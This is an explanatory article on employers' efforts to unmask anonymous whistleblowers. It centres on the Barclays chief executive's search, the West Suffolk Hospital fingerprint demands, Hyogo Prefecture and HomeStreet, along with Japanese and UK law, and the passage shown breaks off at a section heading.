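# Employers' attempts to identify anonymous whistleblowers, and what followed

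## What counts as an attempt to identify a whistleblower

A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger at an organisation, usually one they work for. Many whistleblowers report anonymously, and some employers respond by trying to identify them.

A search is any act by an employer meant to find out who made an anonymous report, whether or not it succeeds. The press often calls this a "hunt" or an "unmasking". The method hardly matters, so an email asking the author to come forward counts, as does checking the printer logs to identify the author. Japan has put a similar definition into law. Japanese Law Translation's *Whistleblower Protection Act* (2004), the English version of a statute that Japan amended in 2025, forbids employers to demand a whistleblower's identity without justifiable grounds "or conduct any other act for the purpose of identifying a whistleblower".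 The ban took effect on 1 December 2026.

Four searches, at two banks, a hospital and a regional government, are unusually well documented.

In June 2016 the board of Barclays, the UK bank, received an anonymous letter. It questioned the hiring of a senior employee and chief executive Jes Staley's role in handling concerns about the same man at an earlier employer. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority later fined Staley. According to its decision, the *Final Notice* (2018), he twice told the bank's security staff to find the letter's author.

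In October 2018, somebody at West Suffolk Hospital in England wrote to a patient's widower, alleging a cover-up over an anaesthetist who had injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient. *West Suffolk Review* (2021), an independent review by Christine Outram, describes how managers asked people they suspected of writing the letter for fingerprints and handwriting samples.

In 2024 a document accused the governor of Hyogo Prefecture, in western Japan, of wrongdoing, and the prefecture then identified the author as a former head of one of its regional bureaus, as 毎朝日 reported in *兵庫県、守秘義務違反容疑で県警に告発状 週刊文春への情報提供者も* (2025), a republished newspaper article. Otomo (大友, 2025) recounts in *泰山鳴動して鼠0匹？*, a law-journal article critical of the case against the governor, that the prefectural assembly later passed a unanimous vote of no confidence in him.

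In April 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, asked the US bank HomeStreet for accounting documents. The bank had no letter from a whistleblower, but it presumed that one had complained and set about finding out who, according to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017).

| Case | Who searched, and when | Did the search find the author? | Main consequence |
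|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | The chief executive, through the bank's security staff, June to August 2016 | No | The FCA fined him £321,200; a second UK regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined him too |
| West Suffolk Hospital | Hospital executives, 2018–19 | No, though they accused one of seven suspects | Outram found the search flawed, intimidating and disproportionate |
| Hyogo Prefecture | The prefectural government, 2024 | Yes; the author has since died | The governor lost office after the no-confidence vote and stood again |
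| HomeStreet | The bank, 2015 | Unclear; the bank suspected at least one person | A $500,000 penalty from the SEC, which also covers accounting charges |

Staley thought the first Barclays letter fell outside the bank's whistleblowing policy because its author claimed to be a shareholder and the policy covered employees. But an anonymous author can claim to be anyone, so an employer that searches for an outsider may well find a member of staff. The bank's own whistleblowing team handled internal and external reports alike, partly because it could not tell them apart.

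### Anonymous and confidential reports

A report is confidential when the recipient knows who made it and has promised not to pass the name on. It is anonymous when even the recipient does not know. Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* points out that people often confuse the two. Confidentiality fails when someone reveals the name, while anonymity fails when someone works out who made the report.

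The text of a report can be enough to identify the person who wrote it. If three people attended a meeting, an account of it has three possible authors. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* advises organisations to warn people who report in confidence that the nature of their disclosure may reveal who they are, but to word the warning so that it doesn't deter them from reporting.

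The recipient of an anonymous report often cannot ask the whistleblower further questions or tell them what happened, and gaps in the account may leave the matter unresolved. Some organisations tell staff that they can offer anonymous whistleblowers less protection, because no document links the worker to the report. Transparency International says anonymous whistleblowers should have full protection if someone later identifies them without their consent.

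People accept these drawbacks mainly because they fear retaliation, which means harm done to a person because they reported. The UK legal term is detriment. Dismissal and demotion are the obvious forms, but *公益通報ハンドブック* (2026), a Japanese government handbook on the amended Act, also lists poor appraisals, unfavourable transfers, smaller bonuses, and giving a person no work or only menial tasks. An employer can retaliate only against someone it has identified, or believes it has identified. Professor Brown told a committee of the Parliament of Australia that a law protecting only those who give their names amounts to telling people to report if they are prepared to "paint a target on themselves".

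NAVEX, a company that sells reporting hotlines, says that more than half of the reports it receives are anonymous, often because people are unsure what will happen next. Staff at West Suffolk had reason to be unsure. Less than three months before the anonymous letter, a senior anaesthetist who had raised the same self-injection incident under her own name went to a meeting about it, where two executives confronted her with complaints about her conduct.

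### Three things that are not searches

An employer can investigate a report's allegations without knowing who wrote it. The SPSO's *Anonymity and unnamed concerns*, guidance from the ombudsman for Scottish public services, tells health service managers to record as much information as they can and investigate appropriately, though it acknowledges that missing information may make this impossible. Investigators can also protect the author by hiding the fact that a report prompted the inquiry. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency (消費者庁) suggests several ways to do this in *公益通報者保護法に基づく指針（令和３年内閣府告示第118号）の解説（案）* (2026), a draft commentary on official guidelines. The employer can present the inquiry as a surprise audit, run dummy inquiries in other departments, wait for a scheduled review, or begin with side issues.

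Investigating an allegation can look like trying to identify its author, since an investigator who interviews the few people with relevant knowledge will probably speak to the author. A useful test is whether a step could reveal anything about the allegation. At Barclays, security staff obtained the date, time, place and cost of the postage on the letter, none of which could show whether the bank had hired somebody properly.

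Asking an anonymous author for more detail is also legitimate in most cases, and the Consumer Affairs Agency encourages it. An employer can invite the author to write from an email address that doesn't show their name, use an outside intermediary that withholds the name, or set up a dedicated chat system. But a question that helps an investigator, such as "Where were you when you saw this?", can also help identify the author. The agency permits such questions only if the person asking is a designated handler with a legal duty of secrecy and the employer cannot carry out the necessary investigation or correction without knowing how the author noticed the wrongdoing.

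Leak investigations, which try to find out who gave confidential information to outsiders, are the hardest cases to classify. A company whose customer list turns up at a competitor can look for the person responsible without threatening anyone's ability to report wrongdoing. But if the person passed on the information to expose wrongdoing, the investigation counts as an attempt to identify a whistleblower.

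Hyogo Prefecture (兵庫県) faced this question in 2025, when it set up a committee to examine apparent leaks of its information online and in the press. According to the prefecture's *県保有情報漏えい指摘に係る刑事告発に関する不起訴処分* (2026), the committee first had to establish whether the published material matched the prefecture's own and whether the Whistleblower Protection Act covered the act of taking it out. It would trace the leak only if the material matched and the Act gave no protection. That order is sensible, because a finding of protection comes too late once the employer has the name. But the prefecture also asked the committee to examine a magazine article on how officials had identified the author of the original document, as 毎朝日 reported. Whoever spoke to the magazine was disclosing the search for that author, so an inquiry into that person is hard to distinguish from a second search for a whistleblower.

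### Why employers search

The people who ordered these searches had reasons, and some of the reasons deserve a proper answer.

At Barclays, Staley believed the first letter was false and malicious, and at West Suffolk, the hospital's executives thought theirs was an attempt to undermine colleagues. Some reports are malicious, and Barclays' policy allowed the bank to take steps to identify and discipline a whistleblower, but only after the whistleblowing team had found that the allegations were false and that the author had made them maliciously. A malicious author can still be right, and Staley himself thought that some of the historic allegations about his colleague were true. An allegation can also be unproven without being false. In July 2016 the bank's compliance department told Staley that the claims about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated, and also that this was not an occasion for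 identifying anyone.

The FCA records that Staley wanted to find the senders to prove that the letters were not whistleblowing and that their contents were false. This was backwards, because he needed those findings to justify the search in the first place. Mixed motives do not justify such a search either. Japan's Act excludes reports made for a wrongful purpose, but the *公益通報ハンドブック* explains that ill feeling towards an employer, alongside other motives, does not amount to a wrongful purpose.

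Another reason to identify a whistleblower is to protect the colleague whom the report accuses. Staley thought the bank owed its employees this protection, and he saw the letter as an attempt to "assassinate" the man's character. Employers do have this duty, because a false accusation can do lasting damage and an anonymous accuser risks little by making one. But the colleague needs a credible finding that the accusation is unfounded, and learning the author's name doesn't provide one. The finding is also less credible if someone with a conflict of interest has steered the inquiry. Staley had such a conflict because part of the report complained about his own conduct, which gave him a personal stake in a matter he was helping to decide.

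West Suffolk's managers also had a third justification, that somebody had misused data. They assumed that the letter's author must have taken the widower's address from the patient's hospital records, and they opened an investigation into a breach of information rules. Hospitals do have to protect patient records, but the assumption was weak because paper notes and labels carrying patient details were in use around the hospital, and the police had already said that they had no evidence of a crime. One test of such a justification is whether the employer would have gone to the same lengths over the same breach if no embarrassing letter had followed. Outram could find nobody who knew of another case of an NHS body asking staff for fingerprints.

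Finally, an employer may want to stop further reports. When a second letter arrived at Barclays, Staley suspected a campaign against the bank and its recruitment of senior people, and he ordered the search to prevent more allegations. This is the least defensible of the four reasons, because stopping false reports only saves investigators some time, while stopping true ones deprives the employer of information it needs. The FCA objected in particular to steps that others could see as pressure on the author to withdraw the complaint or not repeat it.

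All of these reasons shift attention from the allegation to its author. Outram observed that the West Suffolk executives could have asked why somebody had sent the letter as well as who had sent it, but she received no evidence that anyone had considered why. She thought the letter itself was wrong, but concluded that it gave the hospital a chance to look again at the original incident and at whether staff trusted the proper channels. Jina Choi, who directed the SEC's San Francisco office, said in response to the HomeStreet case that companies that concentrate on finding a whistleblower instead of checking for illegal conduct "are severely missing the point".

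### What a failed search does

Barclays' security staff never found the author, but even a failed search does harm when other staff hear about it. Those who have read a policy promising anonymity now know that a senior person may try to identify a whistleblower anyway. Anyone thinking of reporting has to weigh the chance that the next search will succeed, and innocent colleagues have to consider that it might wrongly identify them.

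The Consumer Affairs Agency emphasizes prevention. It reasons that people hesitate to report if they fear that others will find out, and that an employer may have no effective way to repair the damage once a search has taken place. The FCA similarly argued that Staley's conduct "risked undermining confidence" in the bank's protections for whistleblowers, and that his and the bank's prominence in the industry made the risk worse. Neither body bases its argument on data showing a fall in reports. Such a fall would be difficult to measure because there is no record of the reports people decide not to make.

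The evidence from West Suffolk is more direct. Outram interviewed all seven suspects and found that all but one were still distressed and angry fifteen months after the events. She called the effect on them, on other staff and on the hospital's reputation "nothing short of disastrous". In January 2020 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, cut the hospital's leadership rating from "Outstanding" to "Requires Improvement" and said that not all staff felt able to raise concerns without fear. The search cannot explain all of this, because the hospital had also treated people badly when they spoke up under their own names.

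Staff took their concerns elsewhere. In the summer of 2019, some told the national NHS whistleblowing team about the fingerprint requests. When Outram opened a confidential inbox the following year, 32 people wrote to it, and several gave information even though they feared it would damage their careers.

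## How the search at Barclays was carried out

Jes Staley tried twice to find the author of the first Barclays letter. The first attempt, in late June 2016, lasted a day and ended when colleagues told him to stop. The second ran from 11 July to early August, and nobody at the bank stopped it.

Most of the dates come from the FCA's notice, which concerns only Staley. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) fined Barclays $15 million in December 2018 and examined more closely what other managers knew and did. Both cases ended in settlements, so neither account has been tested in a contested hearing.

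### Two letters in four days

The first letter, dated 15 June 2016, was addressed to the chairman and copied to other directors but not to Staley. Its author used the name "John Q. Public" and claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder. A board member received the letter on 21 June. It was forwarded to the compliance department the same day, and the whistleblowing team there opened a case.

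By 23 June Staley also had a copy of the letter, given to him by someone the FCA does not name. According to Bloomberg's *Staley's Whistle-Blower Hunt Places Barclays Tenure at Risk* (2017), passing him the letter was against company policy, so regulators planned to look into it. *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions* (Cooley and Robinson, 2019) explains that senior executives circulated the letter because they did not immediately recognise it as a whistleblower's complaint.

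Those executives could have prevented the search by keeping the letter from him, but they had little guidance. According to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*, Barclays' procedures did not cover reports that implicated senior management or that executives received directly. The bank had also exempted its directors and most senior managers from the annual whistleblowing training.

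On 23 June two senior colleagues asked Staley to address the directors about the letter. He told them that the personal issues were in the past, that he had made sure human resources ran a suitable recruitment process without him, that the hiring decision was not his, and that he still thought the man a good hire. The NYDFS did not object to this conversation, since the letter accused Staley of compromising the hiring process to help a friend and he was entitled to answer. According to KYC360, it criticised the directors for then failing to keep him out of the investigation. They may have assumed that Compliance was handling the matter, but they had just heard from someone who was both a subject of the letter and a witness, and they could have told him then not to get involved.

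Staley may have had a stronger personal reason to identify the whistleblower than the UK notice suggests, because the whistleblower may also have attacked his own career. The NYDFS first announced that the whistleblower had accused him of losing a management post at his previous employer, JPMorgan, over his dealings with the colleague he later recruited. The department deleted that passage about three hours later, according to Bloomberg's *Details of Staley Allegations Are Revealed, Then Deleted, by DFS*. The deletion does not show whether the allegation was true, and Barclays' whistleblowing team later found the letters' allegations unsubstantiated.

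On 23 June he also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank, and on 26 June he discussed it with another. Both had worked with him and the accused colleague, and he wanted them to support the colleague if the letter became public.

Meanwhile, on 24 June, a second letter had arrived at a Barclays office in New York. Its writers raised similar concerns but described themselves as a group of Barclays employees. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) reports that they signed it "Concerned FIGers", after the Financial Institutions Group that the new executive had joined.

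### The shareholder argument

Staley thought that the first letter fell outside the whistleblowing policy because its author claimed to be a shareholder. He also thought that it concerned a hire rather than misconduct, and that the events had happened at another company. The shareholder argument was his best, and the FCA accepts that he read the policy's scope correctly. UK rules that defined a whistleblower as "any person" with a relevant concern took full effect that September, a month after the search ended.

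The second letter undermines the argument. Staley accepted that the policy could cover that letter because its writers said they were employees, and according to the FCA, he therefore did not try to identify them. But he also thought that both letters probably came from the same source. If so, finding the first letter's writer meant finding one of the people he had agreed not to identify.

He avoided this conclusion by assuming that the author was an outsider, probably someone who had worked with him and the accused colleague at their former employer. He treated the letter writers' descriptions of themselves inconsistently. He relied on "shareholder" to take the first letter outside the policy, but discounted "employees" when he judged who a search might put at risk. Treating the descriptions consistently would have left him no safe basis for a search. If they count as evidence, the second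 letter deserved protection, and a search for the first author could expose whoever wrote it. Otherwise, he had no way of knowing that "John Q. Public" wasn't a member of staff.

The FCA reached a similar view. It said a careful chief executive would have seen that nobody could deal with the first author separately from the second, and that consulting Compliance would have made this clear.

### The first attempt, 28 and 29 June

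On 28 June Staley asked Group Security, the department that investigated threats to the bank, to get the first letter from human resources and identify its author. Group Security asked for the letter that day. It also warned colleagues in the United States that they might have to examine a letter and envelope and asked what their contacts could do to trace a sender.

Human resources never handed over the letter, despite a further request. The FCA gives no reason, so the cause may have been caution or just delay.

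The request came from the chief executive, who had dealt with Group Security before on other security matters, and the department acted at once. It could have checked with Compliance first, since it was odd to treat a complaint to the chairman about a hire as a security threat.

The following day the bank's safeguards worked. Staley met the head of Compliance, the general counsel, the human resources director and his chief of staff. They advised him that trying to identify an anonymous author was generally a bad idea, that Compliance might regard the first letter as whistleblowing, and that he should not get involved or try to identify anyone. Staley was frustrated but agreed. The whistleblowing team told Group Security that tracing the author of an anonymous letter was not acceptable, and Group Security told its American colleagues that it no longer needed their help.

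The head of Compliance had told Staley only that the letter "might be" a whistleblowing report, and this mattered later. The whistleblowing team had opened a case on the first letter eight days earlier, so the head of Compliance could have checked and told Staley that the letter *was* a whistleblowing report. The conditional wording left room for Staley to come back later and ask whether it still was one, which is roughly what he did.

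According to Hamblin, nobody in Compliance wrote the advice down. Nobody at the meeting seems to have told the board that the chief executive had just tried to identify someone who had complained about him, and the board did not learn of the attempt until the following year. His colleagues apparently treated the matter as closed once he agreed to stop.

### The call of 8 July

Over the next ten days Staley had several chances to learn how the bank was treating the letters. On 5 July he received the monthly whistleblowing report, which listed two linked cases about an anonymous letter and an employee's past behaviour. On 7 July he asked his office to find out whether the letters were whistleblowing reports, and the whistleblowing team told his office that they were. Neither Staley nor his office could later recall whether anyone passed the answer on to him.

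On 8 July Compliance told Staley by telephone that the investigation had not formally finished, that the claims about recruitment appeared unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify an author in these circumstances. Staley did not remember the details of the call. The FCA accepted that he had misunderstood it and had come away thinking that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing and that he could decide, as chief executive, what to do about it.

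The New York account makes that misunderstanding harder to believe. In Hamblin's retelling, the head of the whistleblowing team told Staley that the letters were still "a whistleblowing matter", urged him not to try to find out who wrote them, and explained that the narrow exceptions to confidentiality did not apply. The head of the team believed Staley had agreed.

A written note of what was said on the call might have settled which version was right, but Compliance recorded only that it had updated Staley and that there were no follow-up issues or concerns. It could have sent him a short email afterwards, confirming that the letters were still whistleblowing reports and that he must not try to find out who wrote them. He would then have had to stop or defy written advice.

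### Why "unsubstantiated" was not enough

The only exception to Barclays' promise of anonymity was for reports that the whistleblowing team had found to be both false and malicious.

Finding an allegation unsubstantiated satisfies neither half of this test. A true allegation can lack support because the only witness has kept quiet or because nobody kept a record, and the lack of support does not reveal the author's motives. Someone who honestly reports a rumour that turns out to be wrong has not acted maliciously.

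The finding was still provisional on 8 July. The whistleblowing team did not reach its conclusions in substance until about 13 September, more than five weeks after the search had ended. It then found the allegations "unsubstantiated" and found "nothing untoward", but this was not a finding of malice. Parts of the background were also accurate. Staley had instigated the hire, although he took no part in the interviews, and he had known of some of the allegations about his colleague at their previous employer.

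Staley reasoned that because the allegations were unproven, the letter was no longer whistleblowing and the policy had stopped applying. He does not appear to have been relying on the exception. His reasoning would make the exception pointless, because an employer could look for the author whenever investigators failed to substantiate a report, without ever having to prove falsehood and malice. It would also give whistleblowers the least protection when evidence was hardest to find.

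Even if a finding had met the test, Staley would not have been in charge of the search. In practice, Compliance decided whether there were grounds for a search and directed it, and Staley would still have had a conflict of interest.

### The claim of clearance

On 11 July, the Monday after the call, Staley told Group Security that he had clearance to try to identify the first letter's author, although nobody had given it to him, and asked it to work with his office. He did not tell Compliance, the legal department, human resources or the rest of the executive committee what he was doing. He also kept it from his fellow directors, including Mike Ashley, whom Bloomberg identifies as the board's whistleblowers' champion.

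The security department was best placed to refuse the search, but the claim of clearance gave it a reason to go ahead. According to Hamblin, the head of the whistleblowing team had told the security chief that trying to identify a whistleblower was almost always improper, and had instructed him to make no further efforts without express approval from Compliance. "Clearance" sounded like that approval. Compliance had no reason to intervene, because the head of its whistleblowing team thought Staley had agreed to leave the authors alone. Either department could have discovered the contradiction by calling the other.

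Barclays (2017), announcing the results of an inquiry by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, said that Staley "honestly, but mistakenly" believed he had clearance. The FCA also treated his conduct as negligent rather than deliberate. But according to the FCA's notice, Staley had concluded that the decision was his to make, which is slightly different from believing that someone had cleared the search. If he had told the security chief that, the security chief might well have asked whether Compliance agreed, but Staley's wording made the question seem unnecessary.

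Group Security should still have asked, because the whistleblowing team had told it less than two weeks earlier that this kind of tracing was unacceptable, and the person now reporting a change of mind had ordered the tracing. In April 2017 The Independent, citing the BBC, reported that the bank was investigating its head of security, Troels Oerting, over his role. Bloomberg's *Barclays Security Head Oerting Is Said to Depart After Absence* (2017) cited people familiar with his later departure who said it was unconnected with the affair.

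Staley's chief of staff knew even more, having attended the meeting on 29 June, heard from the head of the whistleblowing team a week later that the letters were formal complaints, and then heard from Staley that he intended to find out who had written them. KYC360 reports that the NYDFS found it surprising that the chief of staff neither objected nor checked with Compliance or the general counsel. Although a chief of staff depends on the chief executive and would find it hard to refuse him, this one could have checked whether the search had approval without confronting Staley.

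### How the bank got the postage details

On 12 July Staley's office sent Group Security a copy of the envelope, and Group Security had the original sent to a Barclays employee in the United States. The FCA says only that this employee approached "contacts". In the New York account, according to Cooley and Robinson, he was a cybersecurity intelligence analyst on temporary assignment to an outside organisation that included law enforcement agents. He got help from an inspector at the US Postal Inspection Service, which investigates crimes involving the mail.

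Hamblin reports that the inspector was told the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity". Nobody told him that it was about the hiring of an executive, that the bank faced no imminent threat, or that there was no evidence of a crime. *Banks and Whistleblowers* (Berkowitz, 2019) attributes the false description to the analyst. Neither writer suggests that Staley knew about the description, though he did receive the results.

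The FCA's notice describes a chief executive who misused his own security department. The most serious fact that the New York order adds is that the bank also obtained help from a law enforcement agency by misdescribing the letter. The inspector could have stopped the search by refusing to help, but he had no accurate account of the letter on which to base a refusal.

On 27 July the American contacts supplied the postage details, which reached Group Security and Staley that day. On 28 July Staley attended a board meeting that discussed how the whistleblowing policy applied to anonymous correspondence. The directors approved new terms for the audit committee, requiring it to make sure management could handle disclosures "by any person (including anonymous disclosures)". The FCA cites the meeting as evidence that Staley knew the rules on whistleblowing were expanding beyond employees. He could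 also have used the meeting to reconsider the shareholder argument or ask the directors about the search.

On 2 August, Staley texted Group Security for an update. It replied that it was trying to get video footage of someone buying the postage. The next day it told him that it could not get the footage and had been unable to identify the author. He asked whether there was any way to respond to the author, and on 5 August Group Security told him there was not. The FCA found no later messages between them about the search.

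Group Security already knew when and where someone had bought the postage, so footage might have shown who the buyer was. The PRA considered that identifying the authors would have badly damaged the bank's whistleblowing culture and might have deterred future whistleblowers. Barclays avoided that damage only because its security staff failed to get the footage.

### How the board found out

The whistleblowing team formally closed its two cases on 9 January 2017. At about the same time, the board learned of the search from another whistleblower. Berkowitz says a third anonymous letter revealed the search that January, while Barclays said an employee had raised a concern about, among other things, the bank's whistleblowing procedures. These accounts are compatible if the letter's author claimed to be an employee.

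By then at least five months had passed since the search ended. The security staff and the chief of staff knew about the search, but none of them seems to have told the directors. The board then hired Simmons & Simmons, and the board's deputy chairman, Sir Gerry Grimstone, led the inquiry. Barclays notified the UK regulators in early March, after the preliminary findings, and made the matter public on 10 April. In a memo to staff, which Bloomberg saw, Staley wrote that he had become "too personally involved" and should have left the matter to Compliance.

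The NYDFS thought the silence was partly due to attitudes at the top of the bank. It found that "a few influential members" of the senior ranks had not accepted how much anonymity mattered, Hamblin reports. According to KYC360, one senior figure had let it be known in parts of the bank that people unwilling to put their names to a complaint did not deserve a hearing. Yet the bank publicly encouraged whistleblowing. It had handed out mugs printed with a whistle and the hotline number, and an executive told Bloomberg that Staley had praised a junior trader for reporting a colleague earlier in 2016. Staley knew who that trader was, and the report was not about him, whereas the two letters were anonymous and criticised him.

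### Where the accounts disagree

The sources conflict on several details.

| Question | FCA | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who had the whistleblowing team log the first letter? | The team opened a case without Staley's knowledge | Staley told the team to log it and keep it from senior management (Berkowitz) |
| When did the head of security become involved? | Staley approached Group Security on 28 June | Only in the second attempt (Bloomberg) |
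| Did security stop when colleagues first objected? | Yes, before taking any specific steps to identify the author | No, its head pressed on after a first warning (Hamblin) |
| When did Staley receive the last warning? | 8 July | 9 July (KYC360) |
| Did anyone see video from the post office? | Group Security could not obtain it | The postal inspector viewed videos (Berkowitz) |

Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. The FCA's date is more likely, because 9 July 2016 was a Saturday. Berkowitz's claim that Staley had the letter logged appears in no other account, and it is hard to reconcile with the FCA's finding that Staley first understood on 29 June that the letter might be whistleblowing. The inspector may have watched footage that he could not share, or that did not show the author. The conflict over whether security stopped in June matters more, because a security chief who had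 already ignored one warning would have had less excuse for taking Staley's word in July.

The most important disagreement is over whom Staley was trying to identify. The FCA found that he sought only the writer of the first letter and deliberately left the second letter alone. But a year earlier Barclays, summarising the Simmons & Simmons findings, said that he initially asked for the writers of "the letters" to be identified. *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (Beyoud, 2018) and Orrick (2018) report that the NYDFS also accused him of trying to identify the writers of both. All sides agree that the July search concerned the first letter, since Group Security traced that letter's envelope.

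If the bank's version is right, the shareholder argument cannot explain what Staley did in June, because he was also looking for people who said they worked for him. The FCA's narrower finding may reflect better evidence, since it had longer to investigate and, Bloomberg reported, interviewed Staley twice. But the FCA's notice records that he wanted to stop a suspected campaign "by finding out who was sending the Letters", in the plural. Whatever he said to Group Security on 28 June, he expected the same person to be behind both letters.

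## Why a search can accuse the wrong person: West Suffolk Hospital

The search at Barclays identified no one, but managers at West Suffolk Hospital accused a consultant anaesthetist of writing an anonymous letter to a patient's widower. Outram, the independent reviewer, calls the anaesthetist Dr C and believes the managers accused the wrong person. They had started from a list that may not have included the letter's author and shortened it by a method that nobody could later explain. Then they gave a handwriting expert samples from five people.

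### A letter that was partly right

On 27 July 2018 Susan Warby, who was 57, had emergency bowel surgery at the hospital. Staff connected the line in her artery to a sugar solution instead of saline, and nobody corrected the mistake until the following evening. Meanwhile, misleading blood tests led them to give her insulin she did not need. She died on 30 August. A coroner later found that she had died of a natural illness, to which the unnecessary insulin had contributed.

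On 19 October her widower, Jon Warby, received a typed letter in a hand-addressed envelope. It left him "knocked sideways completely", according to a BBC article republished by the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK, 2020). The writer, who signed as "Operating Theatre Staff", alleged that the hospital had "hushed up" the anaesthetist's self-injection, blamed the anaesthetist for "the mistake with the fluid" and said he should not have been at work.

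The author was wrong about the fluid. The anaesthetist, Dr A, was in theatre that day but had neither prepared nor checked the bag. The claim about the injection was closer to the truth. In November 2017 Dr A, who had back pain, had given himself magnesium and a painkiller through a cannula while responsible for an anaesthetised patient. A colleague reported this more than four months later. Within a day, and without first speaking to the witnesses, two executives decided he could continue on unrestricted duties. An internal investigation followed, and he received a written warning. The hospital had dealt with the incident confidentially, so theatre staff who had heard about the injection would mostly have seen Dr A carry on working.

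### Asking who and not why

The trust that runs the hospital learned of the letter on 20 December 2018, when its deputy chief nurse telephoned Warby about his wife's care. The next day staff noted two lines of inquiry. The first was the allegation about the anaesthetist and what it might mean for the patient's care, and the second was whether somebody had misused her confidential address. The executives pursued only the second, because they thought the trust had already dealt with the injection, and a senior doctor had investigated the fluid error.

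The trust had a serious case for searching. Somebody had sent a grieving man a distressing and partly false letter, and nobody Outram interviewed defended it. She accepts that the trust had to investigate a possible data breach. The chief executive, the chief operating officer and the director of workforce also believed that the letter's author had broken professional codes. They thought both incidents had been handled properly, so they could see no motive except malice. The chief executive answered the complaint that they should have asked why the letter was sent by telling Outram that it would be hard to explain the malice without knowing who the author was.

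That answer is circular. Outram thinks it more likely that the author knew nothing of the two investigations and sincerely suspected a cover-up. The executives knew how the trust had handled both incidents, and they judged the author as if the author knew too.

Managers also did not need a name to test her explanation. She suggests they could have told theatre and anaesthetic staff that the trust had investigated the fluid error and that an inquest was coming, and explained where to take concerns. This might have reassured the author and ended the speculation about Dr A. Confidentiality would have limited what managers could reveal about his warning, but they could have corrected the claim about the fluid, which was more damaging to him.

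Outram also objects to the search on practical grounds, because so many people could have found the address that an interviewee compared the task to looking for "a needle in a bunch of needles". She argues too that pursuing the letter's author would discourage other staff from raising concerns. She concedes that a letter to a patient's family fell outside the NHS policy on speaking up, which covers concerns that staff raise with NHS bodies, but says the author had still raised a concern about patient safety.

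In July 2020 the three executives still told her that they had at least needed to try. A limited attempt was defensible, because checking who has opened a patient's record is a normal response to a suspected breach. If the check had identified someone who opened the record without a reason, the trust would have had something to investigate. The managers continued their search even though it had identified nobody.

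### From 201 names to seven

The first stage was a search of the electronic records from 26 July, just before the operation, to 31 October, about two weeks after the letter was posted. Staff had opened Mrs Warby's records more than 26,000 times in that period, and 201 staff members had opened the section containing her address.

This method depended on two faulty assumptions. The first was that the author had taken the address from the electronic record, when it was also on paper notes and labels. The second was that the log would identify everyone who had opened the record. Several computers in the operating theatres had a shared login, so anyone with access to the theatres could have opened it without leaving a name.

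The letter writer claimed to work in those theatres, which made them the most obvious place to look, but the log was least reliable there. The log was also more likely to identify innocent people than a careful letter writer, because a doctor treating Mrs Warby had no reason to avoid using a personal login, while somebody planning an anonymous letter did. The staff who ran the search told Outram that it could not produce a definitive list of suspects "by any stretch of the imagination", and at least one of them assumed that it was only one part of a wider investigation. But the only other line of inquiry at that stage was a single handwriting sample.

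The investigators then cut the 201 names to 131. In their report, they attributed the reduction to "further analysis", but Outram could not establish what that meant even after interviewing them. On 28 January 2019 they emailed all 131 people to ask why they had opened the record. Nearly all had obvious clinical reasons, and some doctors could hardly believe that they had to justify reading their own patient's notes.

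Two people initially stood out. One had opened the record long after the death but gave an explanation that everyone accepted. The other, a medical secretary, thought a clinician might have asked her to look something up and named two as examples. Neither agreed that this had happened, so suspicion fell on her and both clinicians. In March the investigators reported that they could not identify anyone conclusively.

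Outram thinks many NHS organisations would have stopped there. Instead, the chief operating officer and the director of workforce reduced the 131 names to seven. One senior interviewee said they had "sieved" the names "at a high level", but no document records how. The chief operating officer later told the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, that the trust had selected people who had full knowledge of the issues in the letter, appeared to have no valid reason for opening the record, or had been named by somebody else.

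Knowledge of the issues was a poor way to identify the whistleblower. Several interviewees said that nearly everyone in anaesthetics and the theatres had heard about the injection. Managers had no record of who had heard the gossip, but they knew who had complained to them, so the criterion was likely to single out those people.

Five of the seven suspects were consultant anaesthetists, all of whom had given verifiable reasons for opening the record. One was no longer a suspect after providing fingerprints. Three of the remaining four had already raised concerns about the injection openly. Dr B had filed the original incident report, and Dr C and Dr E had gone to senior managers and then to members of the board. The fourth had raised other concerns about Dr A and was one of the clinicians the secretary had named.

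### Fingerprints and a warning

The police had found fingerprints on the envelope before they decided not to open a criminal investigation. In March 2019 the trust instructed its investigator, the deputy chief operating officer, to ask the suspects for fingerprints and handwriting samples if nobody confessed. He had no experience of forensic work and received no training in it.

He was also not told that most of the suspects had already explained why they opened the record, or that two of the consultants had alibis. When the author posted the letter in Peterborough, one of these consultants was overseas on compassionate leave and the other was in bed recovering from surgery. The trust did not release them from the investigation until August.

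An outside adviser received worse information. On 11 March the medical director phoned Practitioner Performance Advice, an NHS service that advises employers on handling concerns about doctors. According to the adviser's letter, he said that the seven had opened the records "for no clear and obvious reason". This was untrue of the clinicians. The director of workforce was with him during the call and knew about the clinicians' explanations. He told Outram that he had repeated what she asked him to say. Neither of them corrected the error afterwards. Like the postal inspector in the Barclays case, the adviser was an outsider who might have objected if given the true facts.

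Even so, the adviser suggested taking legal advice on whether fingerprinting was justified. The trust did so, and understood the lawyers to be saying that it was a known investigative technique. Whether it was sensible here was a much harder question. The full board might have asked it, but only the chair and one other non-executive director knew of the plan. Other directors learned of it from the press that December.

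Six of the seven suspects refused to give fingerprints. The seventh, a consultant, agreed, and the consultant's prints did not match those on the envelope. In August the chief operating officer wrote to ask the six why they had refused, warning that a missing or inadequate explanation "could be evidence which implicates you". The BMA called the letter intimidating, and Outram agreed.

The warning was also illogical. Unless several of the suspects had written the letter together, at least five of the six who refused were innocent, so a refusal was very weak evidence of authorship. An innocent person had good reason to refuse, because the employer already seemed to have chosen its suspects.

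The trust had dropped its demand for fingerprints by early October, after a backlash from staff. Ashtons Legal's *Suffolk hospital ‘witch hunt’ puts lives at risk*, an article on the law firm's website, gives the reported cost of the experts as £1,512 for fingerprints and £968 for handwriting. These fees were small compared with the time several executives spent on the search over nine months.

### The handwriting evidence

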